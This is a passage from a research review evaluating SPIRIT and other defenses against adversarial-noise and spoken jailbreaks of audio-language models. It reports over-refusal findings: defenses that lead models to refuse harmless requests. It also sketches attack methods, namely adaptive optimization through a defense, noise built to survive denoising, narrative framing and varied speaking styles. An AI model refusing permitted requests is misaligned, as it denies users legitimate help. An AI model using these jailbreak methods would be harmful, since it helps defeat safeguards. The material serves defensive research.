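Transcription shows a different pattern. On test-clean, encoder patching had the lowest word error rate of any defense, and language-model patching got steadily worse as k grew. Perhaps mixing two slightly different runs inside the language model disturbs its choice of exact words, which raises the word error rate but has little effect on chat scores. The word error rates for encoder patching are identical to two decimal places at k = 10 and k = 20 on both parts of LibriSpeech, while the chat and emotion scores changed. This is a little odd and could be a coincidence or a copying error.

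The trade-off between settings is fairly small in the language model. Going from k = 5 to k = 20 stopped 20 more of the 738 attacks and added about five errors per thousand words on clean speech, with no visible change in the chat score.

The other two interventions, pruning and bias addition, lowered the chat score much more at high k. Pruning 5% of the encoder's neurons gave the same chat score as patching them, 6.49, and stopped about as many attacks. At 20%, pruning scored 5.68 and patching 6.33. In the language model, the scores at 20% were 5.64 for pruning and 5.83 for bias addition. A model can apparently do without a few of these neurons, but changing many of them does less harm when the new values come from a run on the same recording.

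### What the denoiser's success suggests about SPIRIT in practice

The 99.21% for denoising is some indirect evidence of how well patching from denoised copies would stop attacks. Qwen2-Audio almost always refuses when it processes a denoised copy of an attacked recording, so SPIRIT would copy activations from a run that ends in a refusal, as it does with a clean recording. At large k, the defended model should therefore come close to the denoiser's success rate.

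The argument is weaker at small k. With k = 5 in the language model, 27 attacks succeeded even though the copied values were exact, and values from a denoised copy are only approximate. The ranking of neurons would also be less accurate, because the difference between the attacked recording and its denoised copy includes any speech the denoiser removed and excludes any part of the perturbation it missed. SPIRIT could then patch some neurons unnecessarily and overlook others that matter. The defense would probably succeed somewhat less often than the published rate, but only a direct test could show how much less.

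### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The three tests also don't cover the refusal of harmless requests, a common side effect of safety measures. Transcription and emotion recognition are unlikely to trigger refusals, and few questions about melodies or street sounds touch on forbidden subjects.

In text models, this side effect can be severe. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four activation-steering methods on four models. They took harmful requests that each model had answered and generated variations of each one. Some variations kept the harmful intent, while others were harmless but had the same structure or used the same alarming words. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, one method raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 18.2% to 87.1%, but lowered the compliance rate for harmless ones from 98.8% to 28.4%.

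This damage doesn't always show up in general tests. With a more selective method, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of the harmless requests it answered fell by 26.3 points. The damage can be avoided, since another method made Qwen2.5 3B refuse 92.5% of the harmful requests and still answer 94.2% of the harmless ones.

SPIRIT should be less likely than steering to cause such refusals, because it doesn't push the model toward refusing. If the model would answer the denoised version of a harmless question, patching should rarely make it refuse. The more likely problem is that denoising blurs a word and makes a harmless question sound harmful. Djanibekov and colleagues don't report testing for this. Such a test could use spoken questions about topics like the history of explosives or the safe storage of medicines.

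## What other studies imply about stronger and different attacks

Djanibekov and colleagues argue that a defense that survives a white-box attacker will also survive weaker ones. This argument holds only if the tested attacker uses everything a white-box attacker could know. The attacker in the SPIRIT experiments knew the model's weights but computed the noise without the defense in place. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and optimizes the noise against the whole defended system, would be stronger, but the team did not test one.

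### Attackers who know about the defense

The SPIRIT paper tests whether noise made for one system still works on a slightly different one. Such noise often fails even when the second system has no defense. Peri and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 90% against the model the noise was made for, but only about 10% against other models. Chen and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction. The comparison is loose, because a model running SPIRIT is much closer to its undefended version than these models are to each other. Still, some of SPIRIT's success may come just from changing the system after the attacker has made the noise.

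Peri's team tested their own defense, which adds random noise to the speech, against an adaptive attacker on one of their models. Without the defense, attacks on that model succeeded 90.9% of the time. With noise 24 decibels weaker than the speech, the same kind of attack succeeded 2.5% of the time. An attacker who took the added noise into account succeeded 68.2% of the time.

To do this, the adaptive attacker had to make the noise louder. The average perturbation went from 60 decibels weaker than the speech to only 10, or from about a thousandth of the speech's amplitude to about a third. Peri and colleagues conclude that even a simple defense gives some protection, which is reasonable where a person might hear the noise. But they stopped each attack after 100 steps, and they note that an attacker who ran more steps might succeed more often. Noise this loud could also fit within SPIRIT's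 limit of 0.05. If the speech has a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1, noise 10 decibels weaker has an RMS amplitude of about 0.03.

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, offers a fuller example of adaptive testing. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed gradients through the defense and the verification system together. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Without a defense, it was 1.25% on ordinary recordings.

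| Defense | Error rate, noise computed without the defense | Error rate, noise computed through the defense | The same adaptive noise, defense removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35% | – | – |
| Added random noise | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |

AudioPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct clean sound. The two PnP defenses from Bai's team use a network to choose noise suited to each recording.

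Adding random noise had a slightly lower error rate than the other three defenses against the ordinary attack, but more than four times the error rate of PnP-Diff-2 against the adaptive attack. A defense's rank in a test like SPIRIT's is therefore weak evidence of its rank against an attacker who knows about the defense. The last column also shows that much of the adaptive attack's noise stopped working once the team removed the defense, so noise can fail on a system simply because the attacker built it for a different one.

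Chen and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2-Audio itself, using AdvWave-P, another attack that adds optimized noise to speech. When they deleted a continuous half of the frequency bins from the finished noise, the attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time on average. In a separate pilot, new noise optimized to use only a random half of the bins succeeded 86% of the time on average. The pilot covered just 20 requests, all of which the full attack had already broken, and its bins were scattered rather than continuous. Noise limited to narrower sets of frequencies succeeded only 0% to 40% of the time. Even so, an attacker who knew the restriction in advance could often work around it.

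No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on SPIRIT. In principle, such an attack would solve the same optimization problem as the original, but against the whole defended system, including the denoiser, the extra runs and the patching. Selecting the top k% of neurons is a discrete choice, so it has no useful gradient, but an attacker could hold the selection fixed during each step and update it afterward. The extra runs would make each step take perhaps three times as much compute, which would slow the attack but not make it impractical.

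An attacker may also have a simpler option, which is to make noise that still works after denoising. The model will then also comply with the denoised audio, and SPIRIT will copy activations from that run into the attacked one. SPIRIT is therefore unlikely to be much more robust than its denoiser against an adaptive attacker. A test of this would have to use denoised copies, because the published tests used the true clean recordings, which an attacker cannot influence.

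### Attacks without optimized noise

A white-box attacker is at least as strong as any other attacker limited to the same small changes to the sound wave. But someone who rewords a request or speaks it in another language changes the sound wave far more and doesn't need the model's weights, so Djanibekov and colleagues' argument doesn't cover these attacks.

Feng and colleagues tested such attacks on ten open models, which did not include Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni. They converted 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, into speech. In three of the attacks, a language model first rewrote the request. Narrative framing, for example, turns it into a role-playing scenario. The other two attacks made 20 versions of each request. One varied the speaking style, including the language, accent and emotion, and the other varied the sound processing, such as pitch and echo. Each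 of these two attacks counted as successful if any of its 20 versions worked.

The table gives average success rates without a defense, with an input filter called VoiceShield, and with a prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The last row shows how often the models refused harmless requests.

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, request spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
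| Text-jailbreak wording, spoken aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 versions of sound processing | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

These rates are lower than the 79% and 92% in the SPIRIT attack experiment, but these attacks are much faster. Narrative framing took about 12 seconds per request and the 20 speaking styles about 75 seconds, including the time to generate the speech and judge the answers. The SPIRIT attack took about a day for one category of requests to Qwen2-Audio.

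The way patching works suggests that SPIRIT would do little against most of these attacks. If someone speaks a reworded request into a good microphone, the denoiser has almost nothing to remove, so the original and the denoised copy produce nearly the same activations. If the two recordings were identical, every neuron's sensitivity score would be zero, and patching would replace each selected activation with itself. The model would then give the same answer as it would without SPIRIT, whatever the value of k.

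This is an inference and may have exceptions. Some of the processed recordings contain added hiss or echo, which a denoiser could partly remove. Denoising artifacts might also turn a borderline answer into a refusal. But an attacker with 20 versions can test them on the defended model and keep whichever one works.

Liao and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen2-Audio and five other models, using harmful requests that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless requests that had drawn safe ones. In the middle and late layers, the classifiers separated the two groups increasingly well, yet the models gave almost no probability to the words that begin a refusal. Liao's team concludes that the models retain the information that a request is risky but don't turn it into a refusal. If so, cleaner audio would not help, because the failure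 happens after the model has extracted the request's meaning.

The evidence for that conclusion isn't decisive. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, and it might pick up other differences between the two groups, such as topic or style. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are only proxies for the model's safety mechanisms.

### Where the noise acts inside the model

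Chen and colleagues also used activation patching on Qwen2-Audio, but to find the layer at which AdvWave-P takes effect. They first removed one frequency band from the noise in attacked recordings, which usually stopped the attack. Then, at a single layer of the language model, they replaced the activations for the whole recording with those from the full attack and checked whether the jailbreak returned.

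It returned in 83% of cases when they made the replacement just before the language model's first layer, in 33% at layer 12, in 8% at layer 16, and in none from layer 18 to layer 30. If the attack had formed gradually and become concentrated in a late layer, the share should have risen with depth. A control band gave much the same pattern, so the early successes were not specific to the band under study.

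Chen's team calls the result a "design-limited null". By a late layer, the later positions in the input have already taken in information from the weakened recording at every layer below. Replacing the recording's activations at one late layer can't undo that, even if the layer matters. The test also used only 12 recordings, so even with zero successes, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

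The result is consistent with the hypothesis that a small set of noise-sensitive neurons carries most of the attack, but doesn't support it. Chen's team replaced everything at one layer to restore a jailbreak, whereas SPIRIT replaces a small share of neurons, potentially spread over many layers, to restore a refusal. If an attack acted through a few neurons in each of many layers, SPIRIT would work but patching a single layer would not restore the jailbreak. An attack spread thinly over most neurons could produce the same pattern.

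The frequency experiments raise the possibility that SPIRIT stops attacks without having found the neurons that matter most. Removing any one of eight frequency bands from the noise cut the attack's success rate from 77% to between 5% and 29%, so a defense may only need to disrupt part of the noise. This fits the finding that denoising and crude changes to the encoder stopped nearly every attack. It doesn't explain why patching sensitive neurons worked at smaller k than patching random ones, though the sensitive neurons also carry more of the disturbance. AdvWave-P is a different attack from the one in the SPIRIT experiments and limits the noise more tightly, so the noise in the SPIRIT experiments may be less fragile.

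### LLaMA-Omni's answers to clean requests

LLaMA-Omni's baseline is 0% in the SPIRIT paper and 41% in Chen's study, a gap too large to be easily explained by the choice of requests. Both studies took their requests from AdvBench. If LLaMA-Omni had refused all 246 requests from the SPIRIT experiments, it would have had to comply with about 78% of the other 274 in Chen's study to reach 41% overall.

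A more likely explanation is how the two teams judged the answers. If Djanibekov's team used string matching for the baseline too, that method may have missed answers that went straight into harmful instructions.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Chen's study, may also have been too strict. In a check against one human annotator, it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless answers. Those were answers to attacked recordings, and the team did not estimate its error rate for clean ones. The judge doesn't flag every answer to a clean recording, since it flagged almost none of Qwen2-Audio's answers to the same ones. But LLaMA-Omni might give vague, harmless answers that it wrongly labels as compliance. The two teams also used different synthetic voices. If people graded one set of LLaMA-Omni's answers, comparing their labels with those from both teams' methods would show which baseline is more accurate.

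### Other defenses from 2025

Three other defenses from the same year work differently from SPIRIT. One of them, *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), adds the same protective perturbation to every incoming recording. It confines the perturbation to selected frequency bands, where it should trigger the model's existing safety behavior with little harm to speech recognition. Jin and colleagues say earlier studies found defenses borrowed from older audio systems largely ineffective against attacks designed for audio-language models. But denoising and added noise, both older ideas, stopped 96% to 99% of the attacks in the SPIRIT experiments, which may be another sign that those attacks were easy to disrupt.

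In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) push the model's activations toward refusal. They first chose the direction of the push by comparing spoken requests, but pushing that way made Qwen2-Audio more likely to comply with harmful ones. They then derived the direction from written refusal instructions and removed the part that overlapped with the model's typical activations on harmless requests. Unlike patching, this method could in principle work on a harmful request with no noise in it.

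Lin's results also suggest that AIR-Bench, which the SPIRIT team used, can miss needless refusals like those Canesse and colleagues found in text models. Lin's team paired harmful questions, such as how to make a fake bank statement, with harmless versions, such as how to obtain an official one. A defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate for the harmless versions from 21.6% to 63.6% but lowered its AIR-Bench score only from 7.43 to 7.31.

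*Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to respond safely to them. Because the attacks target the model as it changes, this comes closer to preparing it for an adaptive attacker. According to Feng and colleagues, it made the model safer than standard safety training did. Unlike SPIRIT, it requires retraining.

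Liao and colleagues tested ALMGuard and SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio alongside their own defense, AEGIS, which checks a middle layer for signs of risk and strengthens refusal in later layers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on three sets of audio jailbreaks. The last column shows the change in the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound harmful, which was 36.8% without a defense.

| Defense | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in needless refusals |
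|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 points |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 points |

ALMGuard did not help on any of the three sets. SARSteer helped on all three, but the model then refused more than three quarters of the harmless questions, although Lin and colleagues report that SARSteer preserves helpful answers. The comparison may favor AEGIS, because its developers ran the tests and retrained the other two defenses on their own data. The developers did not test adaptive attacks.

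No published study seems to compare SPIRIT directly with ALMGuard, SARSteer or adversarial training. The success rates in the separate papers aren't comparable, because the teams used different attacks, requests and ways of judging the answers.
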